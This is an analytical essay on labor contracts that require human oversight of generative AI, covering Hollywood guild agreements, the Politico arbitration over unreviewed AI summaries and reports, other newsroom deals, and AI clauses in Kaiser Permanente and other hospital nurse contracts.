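The studio has the final say under the DGA's *Basic Agreement of 2023* (2023), which provides that the employer's decision "in all business and creative matters shall be final". The same sentence keeps both sides bound by their other obligations, so a studio cannot skip the required consultation and then rely on its final say.

Suppose Leah is directing a film in which a river floods a town, and the studio wants to generate the flood with AI instead of filming it. The studio must tell her about the proposal as soon as practicable, let her take part in the decision if she is reasonably available, and consider her advice in good faith. If she and the producer still disagree, she can appeal to the executive in charge of production, who must listen but may hand the decision to someone else. She may not use the appeal to delay the film or increase its costs, which makes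 her position awkward because filming the flood would almost certainly cost more than generating it.

Leah gets another chance during editing, because the contract gives her an "absolute right" to prepare her own cut of the film. She could leave out most of the generated footage, but someone else can put it back unless she has negotiated final cutting authority.

The contract forbids studios from retaliating against a director for asserting these rights. This protection matters for any overseer who has to disagree with people who might hire her again.

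The penalty for ignoring Leah is much less clear. In television, a studio that delivers too many scripts late must pay at least $1,000 for each day of delay. The AI sideletter sets no comparable payment, so if a studio never consulted her, an arbitrator would have to decide how much it owed.

### What the 2026 contract added

The 2026 contract renewed the sideletter, which would otherwise have expired on June 30. It also added the principle that the director acts as the director whether a camera or a computer creates the images. The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights*, a guide for television directors, sums this up as "footage is footage".

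This closes a gap, because a studio could have argued that nobody directs a generated shot, and might have treated the flood as a visual effect for a producer to supervise. Now, if the studio wants another flood scene after Leah has finished the scheduled photography, she is entitled to direct it too, if she is available. In television, all notes to the cast and crew must come from the director, so a producer presumably should not tell an AI artist to make the waves higher.

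The DGA says the new terms establish the director's "control" over AI-generated footage. In practice, this is the control a director has on a set, where she makes the daily choices but the studio can overrule her. Nothing the union has published about the 2026 deal suggests that the studios gave up their final say.

Studios must also tell directors during hiring talks whether and how they will use AI, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. Directors already had a right to learn about the script, the budget and the creative staff before taking a job. The timing helps because a director has the most bargaining power before she signs. A famous director could insist on a promise to film the flood. A first-time director would probably take the job anyway, much as a background actor accepts a scan. If the studio changes its plans a month after Leah signs, it only has to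 consult her.

The third addition is an AI training program for DGA members, which the studios will fund. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* reported that the parties expected to have it running by the end of 2026. Training should make the director's authority more useful. If the water keeps flowing uphill, Leah needs to know whether to ask the artist for another version or give up on the tool.

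Members ratified the contract in June 2026. *DGA Membership Ratifies New Contract by Overwhelming Margin* (Nolan and Hollander, 2026) gave no figures. In November Christopher Nolan, the union's president, praised the AI terms, then pressed the studios to defend their copyrights, according to *Christopher Nolan Previews DGA's Next Phase of AI Protections* (Lindsay, 2026).

### Crews and the prompt rule

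The International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) represents most of the people Leah would need to film a flood, including camera operators, grips (who rig equipment), costumers and script supervisors. When it negotiated with the studios in 2024, its members had more urgent worries than AI. A grip named Rico Priem had died while driving home at 4:30 a.m. after consecutive 14-hour night shifts, and the Los Angeles Times' *What's in the new IATSE deal?* (2024) reported that his death drew extra attention to working conditions. The contract raised pay by 7%, 4% and 3.5% over three years and provided double time when employers skip rest or meal periods.

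The deal treats AI as a tool. Workers who use their own AI systems can charge the production a rental fee, as a sound recordist does for a microphone, according to Variety. They can ask for a consultation about AI use, and a committee will arrange training. Studios may not outsource AI work to non-union labor.

The main limit on required AI use is that no employee has to provide prompts "in any manner that results in the displacement of any covered employee". This gives workers a right to refuse, but they often cannot know whether their prompts will displace anyone. If a production designer asks an illustrator to generate 40 versions of a town square, the illustrator is unlikely to find out whether the studio would otherwise have hired a second one. The rule also bans only compulsion, so a colleague can still volunteer to write the prompts, even if someone loses work as a result. *AI Terms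 Remain Vague as IATSE Releases Its Tentative Basic Agreement Summary* found it uncertain how much job protection the terms offered, and IATSE did not respond to a request to clarify some of them.

IATSE's contracts already provided severance pay and retraining for members who lose their jobs to technological change, and that language covers AI. These protections help freelancers less because they move from one production to the next. A grip who isn't hired for the flood scene loses four days' work, but he may have trouble showing that he lost a job.

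### Animators and required AI use

The Animation Guild is a local union within IATSE but negotiates its own contract, which covers about 5,000 people, according to Screen Daily. When it entered talks in August 2024, its three main concerns were wages, shrinking crews and generative AI (*The Animation Guild and AMPTP Reach Tentative Agreement*, 2024).

The Animation Guild made the most progress on wages, winning the same percentage raises as IATSE and an additional increase for writers. It also won staffing minimums for writers, but members complained that the contract did too little on staffing. Sarto's *The Animation Guild Approves New AMPTP Contract* reported that studios must give written notice when they use AI, and that workers can consult with the production team about tools that do not rely on generative AI. If the studio still prefers generative AI afterward, the animator has to use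 it. *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms* noted that animators cannot opt out or prevent studios from training AI on their work.

Animation Magazine (2024) reported that three members of the union's negotiating committee, including Mike Rianda, the director of *The Mitchells vs. the Machines*, said publicly that they would vote no because the AI terms were too weak. The union's board defended the deal in *The Animation Guild Releases Statement on Contract Ratification*, saying it "balances progress with leverage". Members approved it with 76.1% of the vote, and Cartoon Brew reported record participation. The share voting no was almost twice as large as in the directors' 2023 vote.

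### Consultation, direction and refusal

A promise to keep a human in charge of AI can mean at least three things. The person may have a right to be heard before someone else decides. She may direct the work, choosing among outputs and ordering changes, while someone else decides whether to use the system. Or she may be able to refuse. The contracts of directors, crews and animators contain all three powers.

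| Clause | Power | What the studio can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Directors: AI use on creative elements | Consultation | Use AI over the director's objection |
| Directors: generated footage | Direction | Generate a scene instead of filming it, and overrule the director's choices |
| Directors: adding a stunt or making one harder | Refusal | Reduce or cut the stunt, or argue that the refusal is unreasonable |
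| Crews: talks about AI on request | Consultation | Use AI over the worker's objection |
| Crews: prompts that displace a colleague | Refusal | Find someone willing to write the prompts |
| Animators: notice and talks about other tools | Consultation | Require the animator to use AI |

The directors' clearest right to refuse concerns stunts. Once a director has the shooting script, the studio may not add a stunt or make one more difficult without her consent, which she may not unreasonably withhold. The same wording would work well for AI. A studio that had planned to film a scene would need the director's consent to generate it instead, and an arbitrator could decide whether a refusal was reasonable. Studios accepted this rule for stunts, where a bad decision can kill someone, and they would probably fight harder over a rule that mainly costs them money.

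### Why the directors got more

The crews' weak bargaining power explains part of the difference. IATSE reached its deal nearly a month before its old contract expired, according to ABC News' *Hollywood crews, studios reach tentative contract deal*. Crews had lost work during the 2023 strikes, and the studios knew that many probably could not afford another stoppage a year later.

But the directors did not strike either, in 2023 or in 2026. How much each group's demand would cost the studios seems at least as important. A studio needs someone to direct a film however it produces the images, and it already had the final say in any dispute, so agreeing that the director would also direct generated footage cost it almost nothing. Promising not to shrink an animation crew would have cost it much of what it hoped to save by using AI.

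Animators were also more exposed than most crew members because generative AI produces images, as they do. It can't do a crew's physical work, although it can make some of that work unnecessary. The more of a job AI can do, the more a studio gains by refusing limits on its use, and the less a strike threatens the studio. The workers who most need protection are therefore in the worst position to bargain for it. In 2024 this was still partly a fear about the future, since a studio would have struggled to make an animated series without artists, but the tools have improved a great deal since then.

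Crews and animators can negotiate again in 2027, three years before the directors, writers and actors. They can ask for the improvements that the other unions won in 2026. However, those unions will still be under contract, so they probably won't be able to strike alongside crews and animators.

### A director without a crew

Suppose, using invented figures, that filming Leah's flood would take 90 people four days, or 360 days of work, while she and five artists could generate it in ten days, or 60 days of work. The studio tells Leah about its plan before hiring her, consults her again during preparation and lets her direct every shot. It has kept all its promises to the directors but has still eliminated 300 days of work.

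Some of the lost work would have gone to the DGA's own members. A flood scene filmed with 200 extras needs assistant directors to move them around. If the crowd is generated, the studio has no such duties to assign, so the rule that those duties must go to a person does not help the assistant directors.

The union seems to recognize this limit. According to TheWrap's *Directors Guild Begins Final Stage of 2026 Hollywood Labor Contract Cycle*, the union had "little ability to halt the rise of AI" and was trying to create jobs by other means. Without restricting AI, the 2026 contract commits studio executives to lobby for a federal tax incentive and limits how often actors and other non-directors can direct episodes of a television series.

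Giving Leah a right to refuse would save the crew's work only if she wanted to film the flood. Many directors would prefer the generated version if it let them show something they could not otherwise afford. In July 2025 Ted Sarandos, Netflix's co-chief executive, told investors that the makers of the Argentine series *El Eternauta* had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires. He said they finished the sequence ten times faster than they could have with conventional effects, which the show's budget would not have covered. Sarandos had an obvious interest in promoting the technology, and the series offers little evidence of how the DGA's terms work in practice. If he was right about the budget, though, AI did not take that sequence away from an effects crew, because nobody would have paid a crew to make it. When a studio can afford a crew, the same tenfold saving in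 time could lead it to use AI instead.

Directors' authority does not protect crews' jobs, and losing the crew can also make the director a worse overseer. On a set, a script supervisor notices that an actor's coat was dry in the previous shot, and a cinematographer sees that the light is coming from the wrong side. If five artists each produce 40 clips a day, Leah, the director, has 200 to review, which takes more than three hours at a minute each. She will probably notice a wave that looks wrong but may miss that the church has lost its steeple. A better clause would require the studio to keep a cinematographer and a script supervisor on generated scenes and give them time to review the footage before Leah approves it.

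## Politico: a human oversight clause tested in arbitration

Politico, which covers American politics, published AI-written text before any editor had checked it, even though its contract with its journalists required human oversight. The journalists' union took the company to arbitration and won in November 2025. The case appears to be the only major test so far of a human oversight clause for generative AI.

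### What the contract required

Politico's journalists belong to the PEN Guild, a unit of NewsGuild, which represents 27,000 journalists across the United States. Their first contract, a three-year deal reached in 2024, took 20 months to negotiate, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. The contract's AI terms combine two kinds of clause.

The notice-and-bargain clause requires Politico to give the union 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs.

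The human oversight clause, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Fail*, applies when Politico or its employees use AI to assist in newsgathering, "such as the collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information". Such use must comply with Politico's standards of journalistic ethics and "involve human oversight". The clause does not specify who must provide the oversight or whether it must happen before publication.

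### Live Summaries and the report builder

The first product, Live Summaries, produced a running account of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that October. Politico put the summaries near the top of its homepage. *Politico/E&E News reporters go to arbitration over AI* (Roush, 2025) reports the union's allegations that one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which the newsroom's stylebook bars, and that the tool attributed political actions to the wrong people. The union said Politico quietly removed these errors instead of following its usual procedure for corrections.

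Accounts differ on how much control editors had. MediaPost describes the tool as subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. According to the union's account of the ruling, there was no human editing at all. Both could be true if editors were watching the page but could not change a sentence before it appeared. In that case, Politico had very little oversight of the tool even with editors present.

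The second product was a report builder that Politico developed with the company Capitol AI. It went live in March 2025 for subscribers to Politico Pro, who pay premium rates for policy news. A subscriber could ask about a topic and receive a report of about 500 words that no editor had reviewed. Each report had a headline and cited articles by Politico's journalists.

In June 2025, Politico staff taped examples of the AI tool's mistakes to a newsroom wall. *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) describes one test in which a staff member asked what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. The tool answered, with a citation, that the weavers were worried about data privacy, and added that the plumbers supported a tax break on tips.

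That was a trick question about imaginary plumbers, which few paying subscribers would ask. An earlier error is more worrying because it appeared in a report that a subscriber could easily have asked for and relied on. In that report, on abortion law in Indiana, the tool referred to the "potential overturning" of *Roe v. Wade*, which the Supreme Court had overturned in 2022. Politico had broken the news that the decision was coming. These examples do not show how often the tool was wrong, though, and Politico's product team fixed some of the early mistakes, including the one about *Roe*.

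### Whether the tools counted as newsgathering

The arbitrator heard the case on July 11, 2025. Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, testified that the report builder was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. He argued that the newsroom's standards therefore did not apply. When asked whether he would publish some of the tool's faulty output as articles, he said no, because it did "not reflect reality", according to *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025). He also said that the reports were not articles.

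Before the hearing, Politico had also argued that the tool was a beta test, that it resembled a search engine for existing reporting, and that it did not replace journalists. The last point was relevant to the notice clause, which does not apply to a tool that neither changes anyone's duties nor threatens layoffs.

Management also disputed that the tools did any newsgathering. This was a serious argument, although Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists "AI" Shouldn't Be Held To Any Sort Of Human* dismisses it as an attempt to get around the contract. Newsgathering ordinarily means interviewing people and obtaining documents, and a tool that rearranges published articles for a subscriber does neither. Live Summaries came closer because it took in speeches as politicians gave them.

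However, the contract's wording favored the union. Its examples of newsgathering include the "organization" of information, which fairly describes what the report builder did with Politico's archive. The clause also covers AI that "Politico or its employees" use, so which department built the tool seems irrelevant.

The argument about the newsroom had a worse flaw. Schatz argued that the reports were exempt from editorial standards partly because no editor reviewed them. If an arbitrator accepted that, a company could escape a duty to review AI output by failing to review it.

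### The ruling of November 26, 2025

The arbitrator ruled for the union on both products. CWA, NewsGuild's parent union, says Politico committed two separate breaches by failing to give 60 days' notice and by launching technology that performed tasks without human oversight. The arbitrator must have treated the tools as newsgathering to find the second breach, but CWA does not explain why he did so in its statement.

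NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) lists the arbitrator's findings. Politico published Live Summaries outside its normal content system and did not correct them, even though they contained factual errors, lacked context and violated its stylebook. The report builder's output contained "glaring errors" and misinterpretations that fell short of newsroom standards.

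The statement also quotes a passage that the union has often repeated. The arbitrator wrote that AI is "the clear winner" if the goal is speed, but that if the baseline is accuracy and accountability, AI, "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival" what people produce. The words "as used in these instances" and "yet" make this much narrower than the verdict on AI in journalism that the union's supporters have taken it to be. Today's models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and in the next case an employer may be able to show that its tool makes fewer errors than its reporters do.

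That evidence should not change the result, because Politico owed the union notice before anyone knew how accurate the tools would be, and the contract requires human oversight of AI used in newsgathering even when the output is correct. In future cases, unions would be wise to rely on those duties rather than on examples of bad output, which will become harder to find.

The ruling does not settle how much oversight is enough, because Politico had provided almost none. Suppose, with invented figures, that subscribers request 300 reports a day and an editor needs 15 minutes to check each one against the articles it cites. Checking them all would take 75 hours of work a day, or about ten editors, and subscribers who were promised an instant report would have to wait. Politico could instead have had editors test the tool before launch, check 15 reports a day, which would take less than four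 hours, and block topics the tool often got wrong.

An arbitrator might accept that arrangement, since the contract requires only that AI use "involve" oversight, even though the other 285 reports would reach subscribers before anyone had read them. Politico might even have argued that the engineers who fixed the *Roe* error were the human overseers. The clause's reference to journalistic ethics makes that reading unlikely, but naming editors as the overseers would have ruled it out.

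### Twenty-one months from grievance to remedy

After the ruling, Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision but that "we must adapt quickly" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*). Politico and the union then spent months negotiating a remedy. In May 2026 the union announced that Politico would shut down the report builder and not revive Live Summaries.

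| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Live Summaries covers the Democratic convention, and the union files its first grievances |
| October 2024 | Live Summaries covers the vice-presidential debate |
| March 2025 | The report builder goes live |
| July 11, 2025 | The arbitrator holds a hearing |
| November 26, 2025 | The arbitrator rules for the union |
| May 22, 2026 | The union announces that Politico has agreed to shut down both tools |

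NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026) dates the grievances over both products to August 2024. But the report builder launched seven months after that, and Tani reported that the union filed a complaint in 2025, so there was probably more than one round of grievances. Either way, Politico launched its second unreviewed product while already in a dispute over the first.

Politico permanently gave up both products, a stronger remedy than the contract guaranteed. The clause does not give the union a veto, and an arbitrator might have ordered Politico only to give notice, bargain and add an editor. Politico could then have relaunched the report builder a few months later. The union's statement mentions no payment to journalists or refund to subscribers.

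But the process took 21 months, more than ten times as long as the notice period that Politico had skipped. For Live Summaries, a remedy could only prevent future use, because the convention was over within days. The report builder apparently remained available for about 14 months, nearly six of them after the arbitrator found that it broke the contract. The company keeps whatever it gains from the tool during such a delay, so it has little reason to hurry.

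Delay also makes errors less useful as evidence. Politico's engineers were changing the report builder during the case, so some of the mistakes shown to the arbitrator came from a version that no longer existed. A company can reply that it has fixed the problem, and the union may not be able to check. The union can more easily prove that no editor reviews the reports, because that stays true until the company assigns one.

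A contract could address the delay by requiring an editor to approve each AI-generated item from the time the union files a grievance over unreviewed output until the arbitrator rules. A company confident in its tool could keep using it, but it would have to pay for the review and so would want a quick hearing. A union could abuse this rule by filing weak grievances against tools it disliked. A deadline for choosing an arbitrator, such as the 15 days in the game performers' contract, would limit the harm.

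On November 17, 2026, Politico announced a test that makes its energy reporting available inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor & Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. A subscriber could presumably ask one of those chatbots for much the same report that the old tool produced, but another company's AI would write it and no Politico editor could check it. Politico could argue that the oversight clause doesn't cover the report because the subscriber is the one using AI. The notice clause might still apply if the service changed journalists' duties. The union should be able to seek better wording when the three-year contract expires, probably in 2027.

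### Why the union could prove its case

Politico already had a stylebook, ethics rules and a corrections procedure, all written for human journalists. The arbitrator could compare the AI's output with these instead of inventing a standard for good AI writing. An arbitrator deciding whether a synthetic performer brings "significant additional value" to a film will have no such document. The existing standards also made Schatz's testimony damaging, because an experienced editor knows whether he would publish a piece.

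The union could also see some of the output. Anyone could read Live Summaries on the homepage, and staff could enter their own questions into the report builder. They could not see the reports that subscribers received, so their evidence came partly from tests they had designed. Even that would have been impossible if Politico had used AI to decide which tips its reporters should follow up, because a bad choice would not have produced a visible error in published work.

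The union had the right to bring a grievance and the resources to pursue it for 21 months. Readers misled by a summary had no rights under the contract. Without the union, an individual reporter would have had to take on her employer alone. The journalists also had a strong motive, because the report builder cited their work in support of its mistakes. Amos Laor, the union's lawyer, argued that newsroom standards are part of journalists' labor rights because their reputations depend on them. Not every group that might oversee an AI system will have such a motive. A warehouse worker may care about an unsafe schedule, but she has less reason to care whether the same software misleads customers.

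### Better wording elsewhere

Other newsrooms had already agreed to more precise oversight terms. A contract at MinnPost, a Minnesota nonprofit, took effect in January 2024 and requires a human to edit and fact-check all AI-generated content before publication (Nieman Lab, 2024). Under that wording, Politico could not have defended Live Summaries by pointing to an editor who was struggling to keep up.

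In July 2024 the publisher Ziff Davis reached a tentative three-year deal with about 60 employees at Mashable, Lifehacker and PCMag. It requires editorial review by "human beings with editing responsibilities", which would exclude engineers. The company must also label AI-generated stories and give union members seats on a committee that discusses its plans for generative AI.

The Ziff Davis deal's most unusual term is a ban on laying anyone off, or cutting their base salary, because of generative AI. The union won it after threatening to walk out during Amazon's Prime Day sales, when the sites publish roughly 100 product reviews and shopping articles that bring in commissions. The ban goes further than anything in the Politico contract, but a union would have to prove why a job disappeared. When Business Insider, which has the same parent company as Politico, cut 21% of its staff in 2025,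 its editor-in-chief told employees that automated tools were not replacing any jobs. That may well have been true, but if it wasn't, a union with the Ziff Davis wording would have had trouble proving it. The ban also would not have stopped the company from leaving jobs empty when people quit.

### McClatchy and the word "substantially"

McClatchy, which owns about 30 newsrooms, uses a tool called the content scaling agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, to rewrite reporters' articles for different audiences. Staff at the Tacoma *News Tribune* in Washington State discovered the company's experiments when a colleague's story about a golden retriever in a motorcycle sidecar reappeared in rewritten form. It no longer made clear that the dog lived in nearby Gig Harbor, according to CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026).

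Unions in the Pacific Northwest proposed that McClatchy publish AI-created content only under human direction and after human editorial review. The company struck out the sentence and suggested limiting the requirement to content that AI had "substantially" created. That word could exempt much of AI's work. If AI rewrites half the sentences in a reporter's article, McClatchy could say that the reporter created the substance and that no review was necessary.

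McClatchy did agree in the draft not to use generative AI for newsgathering, such as interviewing sources and requesting public records. Politico's contract describes newsgathering much more broadly. If Politico's clause had used the same examples as McClatchy's, its management would have had a better chance of winning.

By April 2026, unions at several McClatchy papers had filed grievances alleging that the company had introduced the tool without the advance notice their contracts required. No ruling appears to have become public. Reporters' control over their bylines varies by paper. Reporters at *The Sacramento Bee*, which ratified AI terms in February, withhold their bylines from the tool's stories, according to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). A McClatchy executive said that the company would use reporters' bylines on AI-generated content wherever a contract did not forbid it. Reporters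 at the *Idaho Statesman* worried that withholding their bylines would reduce their page views, which managers track. Background actors face a stronger form of this pressure when they decide whether to accept a scan.

The *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania had no union when the rewriting tool arrived. Its journalists formed one and ratified a contract with AI protections less than four months later, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Centre Daily Times Journalists Of Central Pennsylvania Win First Contract* (2026). First contracts often take far longer, as Politico's did. One organizer credited earlier unions that had fought for the same terms.

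### The New York Times and the case for flexibility

*The New York Times* already forbids the use of generative AI in its newsroom without human guidance and review. When its union asked to put a human oversight requirement in the contract, management rejected the proposal as written at a session on April 27, 2026, saying that the technology was changing and the company needed flexibility. Management offered other terms, including a promise not to create digital replicas of reporters without their consent. ProPublica, a nonprofit investigative newsroom whose staff struck for a day that month partly over AI, resisted for a similar reason. Its chief product and brand officer, Tyson Evans, said it was too soon to make commitments in a multiyear contract.

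Hollywood's studios resisted AI terms in 2023 for much the same reason, and Politico's experience strengthens that argument. Its managers accepted a brief clause on human oversight in 2024, and by 2026 the company had lost two products because of it.

But a company that can change its policy whenever it likes has not made much of a commitment. If the *Times* had launched Politico's report builder, its journalists could have complained that management was ignoring its own principles, and management could then have amended them. A reasonable compromise would be for the contract to bind the *Times* to its published AI policy but still let it change the policy. Before any change that weakens human review, the company would have to notify the union, explain the change and bargain over it.

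The two sides were still far apart in September, when union members handed out fliers at the paper's 175th anniversary gala to protest over AI and health care costs, according to *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* (Katz, 2026).

Several other employers have been more willing to put AI terms in writing. *The Seattle Times* has agreed that AI will not interview sources or write stories, but the union wanted similar protection for copy editors and photographers (Kaste, 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*). Employees of *The Philadelphia Inquirer* have approved a three-year contract with new limits on AI (Editor & Publisher, *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*). On December 7, 2026, Reuters journalists called off a strike after reaching a tentative deal that includes AI terms (Roush, 2026, *Reuters union reaches tentative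 three-year deal*).

Most American journalists cannot use these clauses. In 2022 only about one in six at US news outlets belonged to a union, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited by CJR, though another 41% said they would join one if they could. A newsroom without a union may have the same stylebook as Politico and make the same mistakes on its homepage, but its journalists cannot take the company to arbitration over them.

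## Hospitals: oversight clauses outside the creative industries

Politico's report builder misinformed a subscriber when it got abortion law wrong, but a patient can die if hospital software rates their worsening condition as stable. The patient also has no part in the contract that governs how nurses use the software, and probably doesn't know it exists. Several hospital unions have won contract terms on AI since 2025, and the best documented are at Kaiser Permanente.

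### How Kaiser and its unions negotiated

Kaiser is a nonprofit that provides insurance and medical care to 12.9 million people. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees, including nurses, technicians and service workers. Since 1997 Kaiser and its unions have had a partnership in which they discuss many matters that American employers usually decide alone.

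Kochan, Kelly and Minster sat in on Kaiser's AI talks in 2025. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) describes how 17 union and 17 management representatives met six times between May and August. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs and why before anyone defends a proposal. Management mostly wanted to adopt new tools quickly. The unions wanted workers involved early, and argued that this would save time because workers would spot design flaws before Kaiser had paid for the tools.

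After more than 150 hours of discussion, the group produced *AI and Technology* (Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, 2025), a short statement of principles with two attachments. Talks over pay then broke down. Alliance unions struck for five days in October 2025, and one of them struck again for four weeks in early 2026. Kaiser abandoned national bargaining in February and settled with each local union separately, but both sides kept the AI text and added it to every local contract. *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (Kaiser Permanente, 2026) announced in April that workers had ratified 52 of these contracts.

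Kochan and colleagues believe that traditional bargaining could not have produced this result. Kochan had presented both sides with his own framework for involving workers before the talks, and the negotiators drew on it, so he was not a detached observer. Even so, his team finds that the agreement's principles do not set clear, enforceable limits. Writers and actors bargained in the traditional way and won terms that are easier to enforce, but they have much less say than Kaiser's workers in which tools their employers buy.

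### The argument over "override"

Suppose the software rates a patient as low risk, but Joan, the registered nurse caring for him at Kaiser, thinks he is getting worse. Management argued in the talks that the law already protected nurses' judgment in such cases, because licensed clinicians must make these decisions and answer for them.

Omar, who books appointments by phone, has no license. If the software offers a caller a slot next week but Omar can hear that she is struggling to breathe, licensing law gives him no authority to get her seen sooner. The unions represent many unlicensed workers like him and wanted to protect their decisions too.

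The word "override" became contentious, and the final text omits it. The agreement requires AI to complement clinical judgment and "professional practice", a phrase the negotiators included for workers without clinical jobs. AI must do so "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate".

Omar can cite this text, but it does not establish who decides when intervening is appropriate, and it does not protect him from punishment. If he moved up 40 callers in a month and his manager marked him down for ignoring the software, he would have to persuade an arbitrator that a right to intervene implies protection from punishment for doing so. The directors' contract explicitly forbids retaliation, and one similar sentence would have helped Omar more than the rest of the paragraph.

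In a 2024 survey of 2,300 members of National Nurses United, reported by Healthcare Brew, 48% said that automated reports often did not match their own assessments, and 29% said that they could not override AI with their clinical judgment. The union was campaigning on the issue, so the figures may be high. But even a much lower figure would undermine management's argument that a nurse's license protects the patient. A nurse can be legally responsible for a decision that she can't change in the software, and in that case her license only makes her the person to blame.

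### When workers hear about a new tool

The longest-running dispute was over when to involve workers. The unions wanted a say from "inception", meaning from when someone defines the problem a tool is supposed to solve. Management replied that the earliest realistic stage was sometimes when a rollout was being planned, partly because Kaiser's regions make many technology decisions separately and some of those decisions are confidential. One manager warned that promising to involve workers at inception would lead to grievances, since pilots start in many places and nobody could catch them all early.

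The warning about vague wording was fair, but the compromise is vaguer. Employee input "will be incorporated" into the life of a technology, whose stages "may include" identifying the problem. Kaiser could buy a tool first, then ask nurses how to train people to use it, and still say it had kept its word.

Kaiser's firmest duty is to inform the union, "per local practice", of any new AI tool that monitors productivity or performance. Disputes go through the local contract's procedure. The clause does not apply to software that advises on treatment. It also sets no number of days, so a monitoring tool that Kaiser introduced everywhere at once could require a month's notice in one place and a day's in another. Journalists at Politico had a fixed notice period of 60 days, which made the company's breach easy to prove.

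The unions also asked for an inventory of the AI already in use, but management repeatedly said that this might not be feasible. Kochan and colleagues attribute some of the difficulty to how widely Kaiser spreads its purchasing decisions. The explanation is believable but alarming, because an organization that cannot list its AI tools cannot check whether a person oversees each one. A complete list, updated quarterly, would have been a better first achievement than a statement of principles.

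### Who reviews the tools and who decides

A national task force, with five members from labor and five from management, will hear about planned AI rollouts that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, identify training needs and make recommendations. Kaiser also has more than 3,500 unit-based teams below the task force, in which workers and managers from the same department already meet to improve how they work. These teams will suggest problems that AI might solve.

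The negotiators could not agree on what should connect the two. If a team in San Diego notices that a tool misses symptoms in older patients, the team can record this in the database Kaiser uses to track team projects. But the agreement does not say who must read the entry or how soon anyone must act on it, which is a serious omission for safety problems.

Kaiser makes the final decision. The task force cannot block a purchase or have a faulty tool withdrawn, so its members have roughly the same power as a film director whom the studio must consult. Few of the managers in the 2025 talks chose technology themselves, and Kochan and colleagues urge Kaiser to appoint executives who do. An executive who has heard five union leaders explain why a tool will fail may still buy it, but would find it hard to deny later that they had warned her.

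There is little evidence yet of how this works. The agreement gave the parties 120 days from ratification to set up the task force. That period ended around mid-August 2026, and no public account appears to describe a task force meeting or a tool that changed because of one. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* reported in September that Kaiser was upgrading its project database so that staff everywhere could see AI pilots. *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026) named Kaiser, HCA and the Mayo Clinic as places where workers were shaping AI investments and tool design.

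Johnson (2026), in *Kaiser nurses say AI, workplace surveillance are making their jobs and patient*, reported complaints in July from other Kaiser workers, nurses who answer advice and triage calls. The complaints suggest that Kaiser has the kind of problems the Alliance's agreement is meant to catch. They are not evidence that the agreement has failed, because the nurses appear to belong to the California Nurses Association, which is outside the Alliance.

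The agreement also depends on a working relationship that nearly collapsed within months of the AI deal. After the strikes, Kaiser and the Alliance promised to discuss how to "reconstitute" their partnership. When two sides have stopped trusting each other, a joint committee may achieve very little, but a fixed notice period still binds them.

### Job security and honest reporting

Kaiser's most valuable protection for workers is much older than the AI agreement. Early in the partnership, the two sides negotiated an Employment and Income Security Agreement that protects workers against layoffs during restructuring or technological change. It remains in force, and the AI agreement refers to it. Kochan and colleagues noticed that the AI group rarely discussed job security in detail, largely because the earlier agreement covered it.

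This protection probably helps oversight as well. If Joan reports that a tool makes mistakes, her manager has less reason to suspect she is defending her job. She also has less reason to fear that she is training her replacement when she helps to fix the tool.

Nurses in New York may have lacked that security. In February 2026, nurses at several hospitals, including Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx, ratified contracts with AI safeguards (AJMC, 2026). The NewYork-Presbyterian system, with more than 4,000 nurses in the union, agreed to its first AI safeguards the same month (Fortune, 2026). By July, Montefiore had laid off 12 nurses, and the union called the layoffs a direct result of AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI*. If the union was right about the cause, the safeguards failed to protect these jobs less than six months after nurses voted for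 them.

### Allegheny General and the link to staffing

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract on October 26, 2026, that includes the hospital's first agreement on AI. The contract covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners and runs until October 13, 2029. Eleven days before ratifying it, they had voted 99% in favor of authorizing a strike. Staffing was the main dispute, according to Goldstein's *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (2026). The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) linked the AI agreement to health care workers' growing concern about AI in medical decisions.

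According to Goldstein, the AI agreement protects staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment. That description does not make clear whether a nurse may override an AI recommendation without penalty. "Protecting clinical judgment" could mean that she may act on her own view and that the hospital may not discipline her for it. It could also mean only that the hospital will not let software make nursing decisions by itself, in which case a nurse who disagreed with the software would have no more protection than Omar.

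Pairing judgment with staffing makes sense, because a nurse needs time to disagree with a machine. In a hypothetical example, a nurse named Joan has five patients on a 12-hour shift and spends three hours on records, which leaves 108 minutes for each patient. The hospital then buys AI that saves her an hour of record-keeping, and gives her a sixth patient because she is now more productive. She now has only 100 minutes for each patient, and one more patient's alerts to check. A staffing ratio, which limits how many patients a nurse may have, would keep her at five patients with 120 minutes each.

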